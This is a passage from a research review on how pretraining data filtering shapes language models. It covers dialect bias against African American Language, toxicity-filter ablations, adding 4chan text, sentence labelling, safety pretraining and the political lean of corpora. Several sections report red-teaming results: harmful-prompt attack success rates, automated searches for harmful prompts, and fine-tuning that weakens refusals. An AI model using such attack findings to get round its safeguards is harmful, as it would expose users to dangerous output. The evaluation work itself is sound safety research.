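Deas and colleagues call African American Language (AAL) underrepresented relative to the US population, of which African Americans are roughly an eighth. That comparison is hard to interpret because many African Americans don't use AAL, and those who do may well write mainstream English on a business website. Nobody knows how much AAL a perfect sample of the web would contain.

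Comparing versions of the same corpus is more informative than comparing different corpora. By these percentages, C4 has about 435,000 documents labelled AAL before its word-list filter is applied and about 256,000 after, so the filter removed around 40% of them, compared with 7.6% of all documents. AAL's share of FineWeb-Edu, a filtered subset of FineWeb, is about a thirtieth of its share of FineWeb as a whole. But filters don't explain all the differences between corpora, since neither RefinedWeb nor FineWeb used a learned quality filter and the AAL share is four times as high in RefinedWeb.

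The word list also changed which features of AAL remained. Omitting "is" or "are" was the most common AAL feature in C4 before the list was applied and much less common afterwards. Deas and colleagues suggest that filtering may affect some AAL speakers more than others, since AAL varies by region and class.

### What the counted documents are

Three native speakers of AAL with a background in linguistics checked 1,054 of the C4 texts. They found AAL features in 45% of the texts the classifier had given a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23% of those above 0.9. Many of the texts without AAL features were lists of search terms or of artists' names, such as Lil Wayne. The classifier also selected texts in other varieties of English, including a Bible passage in Hawaiian Creole.

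Weighted by the number of documents at each probability level, the annotators' figures average about 42%, which would reduce C4's 0.07% to 0.03%. This is a guess for most of the C4 documents labelled AAL, because the annotators read none with a probability below 0.5, and those make up about four-fifths of the total. The classifier may also have missed some AAL, such as dialogue in a story written mostly in mainstream English. On balance, the raw counts, already very low, probably overstate how much AAL there is.

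Annotators judged that 51% of the C4 texts with features of African American Language (AAL) were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Most of those looked machine-written. Others came from forum users exaggerating the dialect or companies imitating it, such as an advertisement with the line "Ball out by clicking the link below." Some of these judgements are surely wrong, since raters in an earlier study thought 21% of human-written AAL texts were unnatural or not written by a human.

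Song lyrics are another large source. About 12% of the C4 documents labelled AAL share a run of eight tokens with a collection of hip hop lyrics. Deas and colleagues consider this a lower bound because the collection is incomplete and spellings vary. However, eight tokens may be only six words, so some matches could be coincidence. Lyrics are real AAL, but a model that learned the dialect mainly from them would have few examples of how people talk to each other.

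The annotators also rated 24.5% of the AAL texts in C4 as reinforcing stereotypes and 28.9% as inappropriate for a model to write. The stereotype figure is the least reliable in the study. Agreement between annotators was no better than chance (κ = −0.02) and was measured on an average of only about 14 shared texts per pair.

### Sixteen filters compared

Deas and colleagues tested 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on RedPajama-v2 documents that a classifier had labelled African American Language (AAL) with a probability of at least 0.8, and on an equal number it had labelled White Mainstream English. Thirteen of the filters gave the AAL documents lower average scores, making them more likely to be dropped. Two of the other three used Wikipedia as an example of good text, which is surprising because Wikipedia contains little AAL.

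This comparison probably exaggerates how much the filters penalise the dialect itself. In C4, the annotators found AAL features in under a third of the texts at that level of probability. Many of the "AAL" documents in the test may therefore have been lists of names and keywords, which a quality filter ought to remove. The AAL documents were also about a third shorter, and some quality filters favour longer documents. Average scores also don't show how many documents would pass a given threshold.

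A further test used AAL of known origin: interview transcripts, hip hop lyrics and tweets. Eleven of the 16 filters gave their highest scores to the transcripts, the most natural AAL of the three. But such transcripts are rare on the web. Deas and colleagues conclude that the choice of sources may matter more than the filters, which seems right, since loosening a filter can't add transcripts that were never collected. Developers could add them, but the researchers warn that collecting transcripts without speakers' consent would create privacy risks.

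### Why toxicity classifiers misjudge AAL

Toxicity classifiers can learn bias against AAL from the people who label their training data. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) found that tweets with markers of AAL were more likely to be labelled toxic in several widely used datasets. Classifiers trained on those labels learned the pattern and were up to twice as likely to call a tweet offensive if it was in AAL or its author identified as African American. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found the same bias in classifiers trained on each of five sets of labelled tweets.

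A classifier that gives each word a weight, like those used for Dolma, directly reproduces bias in its training labels. If annotators mark a friendly tweet as offensive because of a word that is ordinary in African American Language (AAL), that word's weight rises, and the classifier gives a higher score to every web page that uses it.

The labels depend partly on what annotators know and believe. Annotators were significantly less likely to label a tweet offensive when Sap and colleagues told them it was in AAL. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to rate AAL as more toxic, while annotators' own race made no difference. The paper suggests that some readers read reclaimed slurs and other AAL terms as obscene.

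Better training can reduce this bias. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained a classifier to detect toxicity while ignoring signals of AAL. This substantially reduced false alarms on AAL and barely affected its detection of hate speech. But Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, still found the bias in most of the tools they tested, including Perspective.

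### What models associate with AAL speakers

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, tested whether models judge people by their dialect. They used 2,019 tweets in AAL, each paired with a version in standard American English, and also ran the test on unpaired tweets. They put each text into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and read off the probability of adjectives like "lazy" or "intelligent". For the paired tweets, an adjective x gets the score

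q(x) = (1/n) · Σ log [ P(x | AAL text i) / P(x | standard text i) ]

A positive score means that the model associates the adjective more with AAL. The prompt never mentions race.

GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 were not trained on human feedback. The five adjectives they associated most strongly with African American Language (AAL) included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". All three were also among the five adjectives that Americans most often chose to describe African Americans in studies from 1933 and 1951.

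Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with its successor GPT-3.5, which was trained on human feedback, to isolate the effect of tuning. They averaged how favourable the top five adjectives were, on a scale from −2 to 2.

| What the prompt contained | GPT-3, without human feedback | GPT-3.5, with human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Text in AAL | −1.15 | −1.03 |
| The word "Black" | 0.22 | 1.05 |

Tuning made the model much more positive about Black people when the prompt named them, but the small change in its attitude toward AAL was not statistically significant. The prejudice against the dialect was therefore present after pretraining, and tuning left it largely in place.

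The models' decisions showed a similar bias. Given only a defendant's statement, they chose to convict in 68.7% of cases when it was in AAL and 62.1% when it was in standard English. When the defendant had already been found to have committed murder, they chose a death sentence over a life sentence in 27.7% of cases for AAL and 22.8% for standard English. These rates pool base and tuned models, but most of the measurements came from models trained without human feedback.

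In GPT-3, switching from standard English to AAL raised the probability of the adjectives from the 1933 stereotype by about 17% relative to the other adjectives. This bias is consistent but much smaller than Hofmann and colleagues' description suggests. They describe the models' stereotypes about AAL speakers as more negative than any that experiments have recorded in people. They base this comparison on which adjectives rank highest, and a small shift in probability can put an adjective at the top.

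Later studies mostly agree. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tested ten models, some base and some tuned, on adjectives relevant to choosing a tenant, neighbour or roommate. All ten associated AAL with more negative adjectives than standard English. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, found the bias in three tuned models. It grew when a model rated both versions of a tweet together, and also when the dialect was named. Kondapally and colleagues present the effect of naming the dialect as contrary to the earlier finding, but Hofmann and colleagues had named a race rather than a dialect, so both results could be right.

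*Aligning to What?* (Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues, 2025) found a different pattern in one base model, Llama 3 8B, which associated both very favourable and very unfavourable traits with AAL and neutral traits with standard English.

### Whether scarcity causes the prejudice

*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) links the bias to the shortage of AAL in training data, describing models as "structurally starved" of good examples. This shortage could well explain why models predict AAL poorly. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) gave nine base models the same reasoning problems in standard English and AAL, and all nine had a higher loss on the AAL versions. The average gap was 0.56, which means the models gave a typical token in the standard version about 1.75 times the probability of one in the AAL version.

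Predicting a dialect poorly is different from being prejudiced against its speakers, though. Hofmann and colleagues found that larger models predicted AAL better but showed more prejudice against its speakers. They also tested Appalachian English and text with random errors, and concluded that a general bias against dialects or non-standard text could not explain the results.

Findings on other dialects also suggest that scarcity alone doesn't explain the bias. Abdullah and Orji included two varieties from Nigeria. All ten models judged Nigerian Pidgin more harshly than standard American English, and overall more harshly than AAL. Nigerian Standard English, the variety used in schools and offices, did better than standard American English when models screened tenants but worse when they chose a roommate. Both Nigerian varieties are presumably rare in web corpora compared with American English,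 so the difference between them probably has more to do with prestige. A language model wrote the Nigerian versions and two native speakers checked them, so they may not match how people write. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) covers seven regional dialects, and every model tested associated their speakers with negative traits.

Hofmann and colleagues attribute the prejudice to web text, including parodies of AAL. They argue that developers filter out open racism but have no comparable step for contempt towards a dialect. This fits the mixture of writers described earlier, because a prompt that quotes an AAL speaker and then describes them may resemble the writing of outsiders more than that of other AAL speakers. If so, adding AAL from parodies or advertisements, or filtering out speakers' own writing, could make a model more prejudiced. Hofmann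 and colleagues did not test this by changing a corpus.

No published experiment appears to have varied the amount of dialect text in pretraining and measured how the model then judged the dialect's speakers. Neither Yang's work nor the corpus audits involved training a model.

In the closest experiment, Barnhart and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo translate 74,806 post-training examples of preferred and rejected answers into AAL, then trained Llama 3 on them. The overall pattern of associations stayed the same. On paired texts, the average trait score rose by 0.16, compared with 0.18 after training on the original examples, so the dialect of the examples made no clear difference. The translations may have been caricatures, since Hofmann and colleagues had found dialect prejudice in an earlier version of GPT-3.5.

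## What filtering does to the trained model

The audits described so far measure what filters remove, but only data ablations can show how the removal affects a model. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues ran the first large set of these experiments, training 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each on versions of C4 and The Pile that differed in age, sources or filtering.

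### Less abuse written, less abuse recognised

The team scored the documents in C4 with Perspective and removed those above a threshold, which they varied from 0.95 down to 0.3. To measure toxic generation, they had each model write 25 continuations of each of many openings, including some from *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a collection of text fragments from the web. They then scored the continuations with Perspective. To measure recognition, they fine-tuned each model on labelled examples of hateful and prejudiced text and tested how well it told toxic examples from harmless ones.

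| Text removed from C4 | Data kept | Harmless openings with at least one toxic continuation | Toxic generation overall | Recognition | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 41.8% | – | – | – |
| Scores above 0.9 | 95% | 40.3% | −9.0% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Scores above 0.7 | 86% | 34.8% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Scores above 0.5 | 76% | 30.0% | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Scores above 0.3 | 61% | 19.8% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% |
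| Scores below 0.06 (the least toxic text) | 92% | 49.6% | +15.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |

The last three columns show changes relative to the model trained on all of C4. The overall figure for toxic generation averages the results for harmless openings, toxic openings and prompts that mention a gender, race or religion.

Models trained on more strictly filtered data wrote less abuse but were somewhat worse at recognising it. Even after the strictest filtering, the data still contained either plenty of abuse for the model to learn from or enough ordinary words for it to compose abuse. If every harmless opening carried the same risk, the figures of 41.8% and 19.8% would mean that about 2% and 1% of single continuations were abusive.

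The recognition losses are small until the last threshold, and each row describes a single model. The paper gives two sets of scores for unfiltered C4 that differ by 1.9 points on one of the recognition tests, so a change of 1% means little by itself. The steady trend across thresholds is more convincing. The study used Perspective both to choose which text to remove and to grade the results, which probably makes the filter look more effective than it is. Longpre and colleagues point out that the decline in question answering may come partly from having less text to train on.

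The team tested quality filtering with the classifier used for Google's PaLM model. The classifier favours text resembling Wikipedia, books and selected websites. Removing the lowest-scoring text improved question answering and, at most thresholds, recognition of toxic text, but it unexpectedly raised toxic generation by 7% to 11%. One likely reason is that good writing can be obscene. The books in The Pile scored high for quality but also contained the most profanity and sexual content, and leaving them out lowered toxic generation by 6.2%. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's audit, the quality filter also kept harmful sentences more often than other sentences.

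The size of this effect is doubtful, however. Much of the increase comes from prompts about gender, race and religion. At one threshold, the rate of toxic continuations for these prompts rose from 3.4% to 4.3%, with overlapping confidence intervals. The 3.4% baseline is for unfiltered C4, which the paper also measured at 3.9%. Using that second set of baseline scores would cut the overall increase at this threshold from 11% to about 6%. Removing the highest-quality text also raised toxic generation, by 9.7%.

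### Worse predictions for minority groups

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) studied which kinds of text a model predicts less well after filtering. They trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, again filtered with Perspective but at much lower thresholds. The strictest threshold, 0.05, kept only 22% of documents and reduced the share of harmless openings that led to a toxic continuation from 44% to 17%.

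A developer can't copy a threshold from a paper and expect the same corpus. A threshold of 0.2 kept 85% of documents in one study, while 0.3 kept only 61% of the data for Longpre and colleagues. The thresholds aren't comparable because Longpre and colleagues used a version of C4 that had not been filtered with the word list, and because Jigsaw changed Perspective over the years.

The strictest filter raised the loss on the least toxic documents from 2.30 to 2.47. On the most toxic ones it rose from 2.62 to 3.52, which means the filtered model gave a typical token in such text about 40% of the probability that the unfiltered model gave it. That was the purpose of the filter. But the loss also rose unevenly on text that was mostly harmless:

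- Before filtering, the model predicted Wikipedia sentences about actresses and actors equally well (losses of 3.414 and 3.412). Filtering raised the loss more for actresses.
- Sentences about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss of any ethnic group before filtering, and the largest increase afterwards.
- Tweets in African American Language (AAL) already had a higher loss than tweets in the English more typical of white Americans (5.53 against 4.77), and filtering widened the gap.

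The biases that audits find in toxicity classifiers therefore reach the trained model, at least in how well it predicts text by and about these groups. The loss can also understate the harm, as Welbl and colleagues prove for a system that screens a model's outputs. If every text of n tokens passes the screen with probability at least ε, the screen raises the loss by at most −ln(ε)/n per token. A screen that rejected 95% of 100-token texts about actresses would raise the loss on them by no more than 0.03 per token, although users would see only about a twentieth as many of these texts.

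Human raters agreed that the filtered models were less toxic, but their ratings also showed that Perspective measured the remaining toxicity poorly. After strong filtering, most of the continuations that Perspective scored as very likely toxic were false positives. The word "gay" appeared in 30.2% of the most strictly filtered model's continuations that scored above 0.5. Perspective also scored the filtered model's continuations of AAL tweets as more toxic than its continuations of other tweets, while human raters found no clear difference.

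*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) found a similar pattern without filtering any pretraining text. The researchers used four methods to make a finished GPT-2 model less toxic, including further training on harmless comments and steering its output with a toxicity classifier. One steering method multiplied perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) by 2.1 on harmless tweets in the English more typical of white Americans and by 4.3 on harmless tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim". With another, the ratio of perplexity on AAL tweets to perplexity on matched tweets rose from about three to almost 400 at the strongest setting. Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labelled comments used in all four methods, because annotators had too often marked AAL and mentions of minorities as toxic. Pretraining filters built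 on such labels have the same weakness.

### Filtering out a viewpoint

A filter can also look for an opinion instead of offensive words. Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, wrote short "trigger phrases" expressing racist or extreme nationalist views. They attached each phrase t to the beginning of a document d and had a language model calculate how naturally it followed. They removed the document if, for any phrase,

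log p(t | d) > −4.0

A white supremacist slogan is a more plausible continuation of a white supremacist essay than of a recipe, so the score partly measures whether the document shares the slogan's outlook. Filtering by this score removed another 3.7% of the corpus after a word blocklist had been applied. Models with 355 million parameters trained on the remaining data wrote less toxic text than models trained on data filtered only by the blocklist, and did better on two standard tests of language modelling.

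The filter was imprecise. People judged 9.4% of a sample of high-scoring documents to be harmful, compared with 0.7% of lower-scoring ones. Another 5.9% of the high-scoring documents explained or argued against harmful views, and most of the others were harmless. Ngo and colleagues also warn that someone could use the method to remove opposing political speech, since it works with any phrase. Of these experiments, theirs comes closest to filtering for values. But they measured how toxic the models' writing was, so it is unknown whether the models also became less likely to endorse the views in the trigger phrases.

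### Adding text from 4chan

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the opposite approach in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. (This is a different Li from the first author of *DataComp-LM*.) They suspected that a model trained on little abusive text represents abuse poorly, and that this makes abuse hard to suppress without damaging something else.

They first tested this in a tiny network with four internal dimensions, which they trained on 12 kinds of sequence. With more kinds than dimensions, the network has to let some of them share directions in its activations. If vᵢ is the direction for kind i, with length 1, its entanglement is

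Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other kinds j

A direction's entanglement is 0 if the direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them. The direction for a rare kind of data was more entangled than the others, and its entanglement fell as the researchers added more examples of that kind. If toxicity works the same way, pushing a model away from it will disturb fewer unrelated concepts when the model has seen more toxic text.

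The team then trained models with about a billion parameters on C4 plus text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They kept the amount of C4 fixed and raised 4chan's share of the total from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, with two training runs at each step. They then trained simple classifiers on the activations of each model's 384 attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in a text, to see how the models represented toxicity. With 25% 4chan text, the classifiers' average accuracy was about one point higher than with none. More heads also reached high accuracy, which mattered more for what followed.

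To suppress toxicity, the team shifted the activations of 30 attention heads away from the toxic direction as the model generated text. They tested the models on openings from ToxiGen, a dataset about minority groups, and on the openings from the web.

| 4chan share | Steering | Toxicity, ToxiGen | Toxicity, web openings | Loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
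| 0% | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 0% | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| 0% | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained partly on 4chan text was considerably more toxic than the model trained only on C4, but it was less toxic at each strength of steering. The benefit was largest when 4chan text made up 10% of the training data. Above that share, toxicity under steering rose again, though it stayed below that of the model trained only on C4.

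Comparing the models at equal steering strengths exaggerates the advantage of adding 4chan text, because medium and strong steering did more damage to the 4chan model's general predictions. It is fairer to compare settings with a similar loss, such as medium steering of the 4chan model (2.85) and strong steering of the C4 model (2.88). At those settings, the 4chan model was much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 versus 19.8) but no less toxic on the web openings (14.3 versus 13.3). The researchers had also trained their classifiers for individual heads on ToxiGen text, which may have helped on that test. The weak steering results are better evidence for adding 4chan text, since the weakly steered 4chan model roughly matched the C4 model under medium steering on the web openings, at a lower loss.

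The effect also appeared with more common kinds of tuning. After training on pairs of better and worse answers, the ToxiGen score was 38.9 for the model without 4chan text and 27.5 for the one with 10%. After training on example dialogues alone, the scores were nearly the same, at 39.3 and 37.6. Li and colleagues also attacked the models with prompts designed to produce harmful answers. Under strong steering, the attacks succeeded 38.5% of the time with 4chan text and 46% without it, but there were only 200 prompts, so the gap could be due to chance.

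Li and colleagues greatly overstate their result when they call it a definitive answer to whether developers should filter toxic text. They tested one size of model on at most 26 billion tokens, while Olmo 3 was trained on trillions. A larger model has more internal dimensions and might represent toxicity well with far less of it in the training data. Their comparison corpus, C4, was also unusually clean because it had been filtered with a word list. Ordinary web text may already contain enough abuse for a model to represent toxicity well. The team also did not test what else the models learned from the 4chan posts, such as the politics of the "politically incorrect" board they came from.

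### Labelling sentences

Another option is to keep the toxic text and label it as toxic. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, split documents from The Pile into sentences, scored each sentence with a toxicity classifier, and put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. They trained models with 124 million parameters to predict both the text and the markers. To generate text, they prompted the model with the "good" marker.

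In the mixture of writers described earlier, the marker is part of the prompt and shifts the weight towards writers whose sentences passed the classifier. The average toxicity of the model's output fell from 0.0141 to 0.0011, and its general abilities stayed close to those of an ordinary model. The team also labelled sentences containing personal information and lines of code that broke style rules. Deleting the worst documents came first or second at reducing unwanted output in all three tasks, but in the personal information and code style tasks it reduced general ability more than any other method they tried.

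Labels worked better when they were used throughout pretraining than when they were added later. For personal information, the score for unwanted output was 0.0013 with labels from the start, 0.0018 with labels for the second half of training, and 0.0023 with labels for the last tenth. This fits an earlier finding in *RealToxicityPrompts*, where further training on harmless text made a model less toxic when it wrote without a prompt, but prompts could still bring out toxic text. Even the models of Korbak and colleagues gave worse answers with each of the ten rounds of an automated search for harmful prompts.

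The evidence for labels is less consistent in the experiments with 4chan text. For comparison, Li and colleagues tried two existing methods that write a toxicity score or a short description into the training text. These roughly halved toxicity on ToxiGen, from 41.4 to 22.0 and 19.0, but only lowered it from 31.2 to 28.3 and 30.1 on the web openings. Their labels differed in form from Korbak's markers, and their models were about eight times as large, so it is unclear why the results differ from Korbak's.

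### Rewriting unsafe text

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) combined deletion with several kinds of added text. They scored web pages from 0 (safest) to 5 and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different selections. They used Llama 3.1, an existing 8-billion-parameter language model, to rewrite moderately unsafe pages with context and warnings. It turned one page showing a postcard of a lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. The worst pages were turned into dialogues in which one speaker refuses a harmful request, and then into educational articles about why such requests are wrong.

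The team then safety-tuned all the models, fine-tuned them on harmless mathematics problems, and then measured how often they complied with harmful requests.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only pages with the safest score | 43.8% |
| With rewritten pages added | 33.6% |
| With refusals added as well | 25.1% |
| With moral education added as well | 20.0% |

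Tagging unsafe text during pretraining, and choosing words that made the tag unlikely to come next when generating text, reduced the rate to about 8%. When the team introduced the tags only during later tuning, the rate was about 30%.

Deletion alone made the models slightly less safe. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model can't learn how to respond to unsafe text it has never seen. That would fit Longpre and colleagues' finding that filtering made models worse at recognising harmful text, since a model has to recognise a harmful request in order to refuse it. But keeping only the safest pages also left a smaller and different set of texts, which could explain the result too, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations. The result is compatible with the finding that filtering makes models less abusive, because complying with a harmful request is different from writing insults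 unprompted.

Safety tuning brought all the models' rates close to zero before the mathematics training, so the table mostly measures how well that tuning survived. The team also tested base models directly, and harmful prompts succeeded 44% of the time after ordinary pretraining and 11% after the full set of changes. Some of this improvement is unsurprising because the added refusals closely resemble the dialogues that developers normally use in post-training. The benefit came from new text describing the wanted behaviour, as it did with Tice and colleagues' stories about well-behaved AI systems.

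### Removing knowledge

Some developers instead filter to keep a model from learning dangerous facts. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) argues that filtering pretraining data can give open-weight models safeguards that resist tampering. But filtering that keeps out dangerous facts won't necessarily change a model's dispositions, as the earlier mixture formula shows.

Developers can make a model less abusive by lowering P(k|x), the weight on abusive writers, for the prompts people ordinarily use, though the model may still be able to write abuse. To remove a recipe for a weapon, they need p(y|x,k), the probability that a writer of kind k would produce the recipe, to be negligible for every kind of writer and every prompt, because a malicious user needs only one prompt that works. An average over ordinary prompts is therefore a sensible measure of how abusive a model is, but a poor measure of whether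 the recipe has been removed.

Deletion is also better suited to removing knowledge. A model can assemble an insult it has never seen from common words, but it can't easily reconstruct a long laboratory procedure from unrelated text. Fine-tuning that weakens a model's refusals doesn't supply the missing steps, so an attacker would have to find them and train the model on them. The argument for keeping 4chan text doesn't apply here either, since a model can learn to recognise a request for help making a weapon without having read the instructions. However, a model that lacks the instructions may still be willing to help someone who pastes them into the prompt.

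Filters for knowledge need not remove whole documents. In token-level filtering, developers mark individual tokens and leave them out of the loss:

L = −(1/T) · Σ mₜ · log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here mₜ is 0 for a marked token and 1 for any other. If the marked tokens stay in the text, the model uses them as context but isn't trained to produce them. The model could then still learn everything else in a medical article that contains one dangerous paragraph. However, a classifier has to judge much smaller pieces of text, and the model may infer some of the missing content from what surrounds it. For toxicity, some evidence favours smaller units, since Korbak and colleagues found that markers worked substantially better on sentences than on whole documents.

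### Deleting, labelling or keeping toxic text

The best choice depends largely on who will run the model. A company that runs its own model can screen the output instead of the corpus. Welbl and colleagues tried this with their unfiltered model by generating up to four continuations and keeping the first that a separate classifier accepted. With this screening, 5% of harmless openings led to a toxic continuation, compared with 17% for the model trained on the most strictly filtered text. Such a company can also apply steering or a "good" marker to every request, which makes it practical to keep or label the text.

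When a developer publishes a model's parameters, users can switch off the steering or start the model with the "bad" marker. Keeping extra toxic text then looks much riskier, because the unsteered 4chan model was the most toxic in the table. Deletion has an advantage here because it changes the base model itself. If a developer does delete toxic text, a moderate threshold seems better. In the experiments on C4, a threshold of 0.5 reduced toxic generation to 35% below the baseline. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 reduced it to 52% below the baseline, but nearly tripled the loss in recognition.

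Labelling keeps text that filtering would delete, but it relies on the same classifiers. If a classifier marks friendly AAL tweets as bad, a model that always starts from the "good" marker will tend to avoid the dialect, even though it was trained on those tweets and may understand them. Xu and colleagues expected this bias in models that use such labels to guide their writing. Korbak and colleagues' main tests of toxicity and general ability did not compare dialects, so a developer who chooses labelling for the sake of minority speakers would need to check that the model still writes in their dialects.

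## Political text and political stance

Chatbots tend to give left-leaning answers to political questions. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) cites numerous studies that report a mild to strong lean. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) found that the lean was strongest in English and tended to grow with model size, while Turkish and Romanian prompts sometimes produced centrist or right-leaning answers. It suggests that liberal web text may be the cause but did not test this. Other researchers have compared the political content of corpora with models' answers, and a few have changed the training text to see whether the model changes.

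### Left-leaning and right-leaning documents

Ceron and colleagues drew random samples from four pretraining corpora and from the example dialogues that the Allen Institute used to tune Olmo 3, leaving out code and mathematics. They also used all of a smaller tuning dataset of better and worse answers, and removed non-English documents from every set. Two language models, Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4, then labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, based on its wording, positions and omissions. The researchers kept the left or right label if the other model chose neutral, and used Gemma's label if one model chose left and the other right.

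| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining Olmo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Midtraining Olmo 3 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pretraining Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example dialogues | Post-training Olmo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
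| Better and worse answers | Post-training Olmo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

The team checked the labels against 2,923 news articles that people had already rated. The two models together found 59% of the left-leaning articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones. If they miss documents at the same rates in Dolma 3, its true ratio is about 2.25.

False alarms are harder to correct for. The models labelled 14% of the neutral news articles as left or right. They labelled only 6% of Dolma 3 as left or right, so they must mislabel a smaller share of ordinary web pages, most of which have nothing to do with politics. But even a 2% false alarm rate would account for about a third of the documents labelled political, because neutral pages are so numerous. The team's second check used documents from Dolma but included no neutral ones, so the actual rate is unknown.

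Ceron and colleagues also found that 84.6% of the Dolma 3 documents from 94 popular American news sites came from left-leaning sites, even though left-leaning outlets block AI crawlers more often than right-leaning ones. However, 74 of the 94 sites (79%) were left-leaning, so a corpus that drew equally on all of them would give nearly the same figure. The count also covers only documents that the two models had labelled left or right. The excess of left-leaning text is probably real, since it appears in every dataset, but the ratios are rough.

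### Matching documents to models

A corpus can lean left overall and still vary a lot from one policy to another. To measure this, Ceron and colleagues had another language model, GPT-5.4 mini, judge whether documents supported or opposed each of eight policies. With S supporting documents and O opposing ones, a corpus's stance is

stance = (S − O) / (S + O)

In The Pile, 1,061 documents supported more environmental protection and 313 opposed it, which gives a stance of 0.54. The paper's counts for two of the corpora give these stances:

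| Policy | Left-wing position | RefinedWeb | The Pile |
|---|---|---|---|
| More environmental protection | Support | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Liberal society (minority rights, gender equality) | Support | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Larger welfare state | Support | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Open foreign policy | Support | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Restrictive migration policy | Oppose | −0.09 | −0.07 |
| Law and order | Oppose | −0.13 | −0.16 |
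| Restrictive financial policy (spending cuts) | Oppose | −0.41 | −0.47 |
| Liberal economic policy (free markets) | Oppose | −0.49 | −0.47 |

The team used the 239 statements from European voting-advice websites described earlier to measure the models' stances on the same eight policies. The Olmo 3 base model's stances correlated at 0.92 with those in Dolma 3 and at 0.91 with those in Dolmino 3. The correlation was 0.88 between Falcon 2 and RefinedWeb. It was 0.66 between Pythia and The Pile, which was not statistically significant.

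These correlations are high, but each rests on only eight points, and even for Falcon 2 the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.46 to 0.98. The wording of the policies also makes a high correlation easy to get. The left supports four of them and opposes the other four, so any left-leaning model will tend to have positive scores on the first four and negative scores on the rest, as the corpora do. A model that leaned left by the same amount on all eight would correlate with RefinedWeb at 0.91, higher than Falcon 2 does. The result therefore shows that the corpora and the models both lean left, but gives little evidence about whether a model learns its corpus's stance on each issue.

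The corpora also resemble one another too closely to show much about the effect of the data. Their stances correlate with each other at 0.96 on average. If a model correlates with its own corpus at r₁, and that corpus correlates with another at r₂, the model's correlation with the other corpus must be at least

r₁r₂ − √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

Olmo 3's political stances have a correlation of 0.92 with those in its own training corpus, Dolma 3, and the stances in Dolma 3 have a correlation of 0.956 with those in RefinedWeb, another model's corpus. The correlation between Olmo 3's stances and those in RefinedWeb must therefore be at least 0.76. A sample that included a right-leaning corpus and a model trained on it would be far more informative.

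Another weakness is that language models did the labelling. If they lean left, as most assistants do, they may label left-wing assumptions as neutral, which would fit their lower success at finding left-leaning articles. GPT-5.4 mini's labels for support and opposition were right 78% of the time on a test set of 200 documents, but only 69% of the time for law and order. Any systematic errors it shares with the tested models could raise the correlations. Ceron and colleagues do not claim that the data caused the models' stances, and they say changing the data might not change the model proportionally.

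The paper also concludes that curation changes the strength of a corpus's stances more than their direction. All four pretraining corpora lean the same way on every policy. But The Pile and RefinedWeb, which it calls the least curated, differ significantly from Dolma 3 and Dolmino 3 on foreign policy and free markets, and the difference on free markets is roughly a factor of two. Curation may not be the reason, because the corpora also date from different years, and The Pile is itself curated, since its makers chose its 22 sources by hand.

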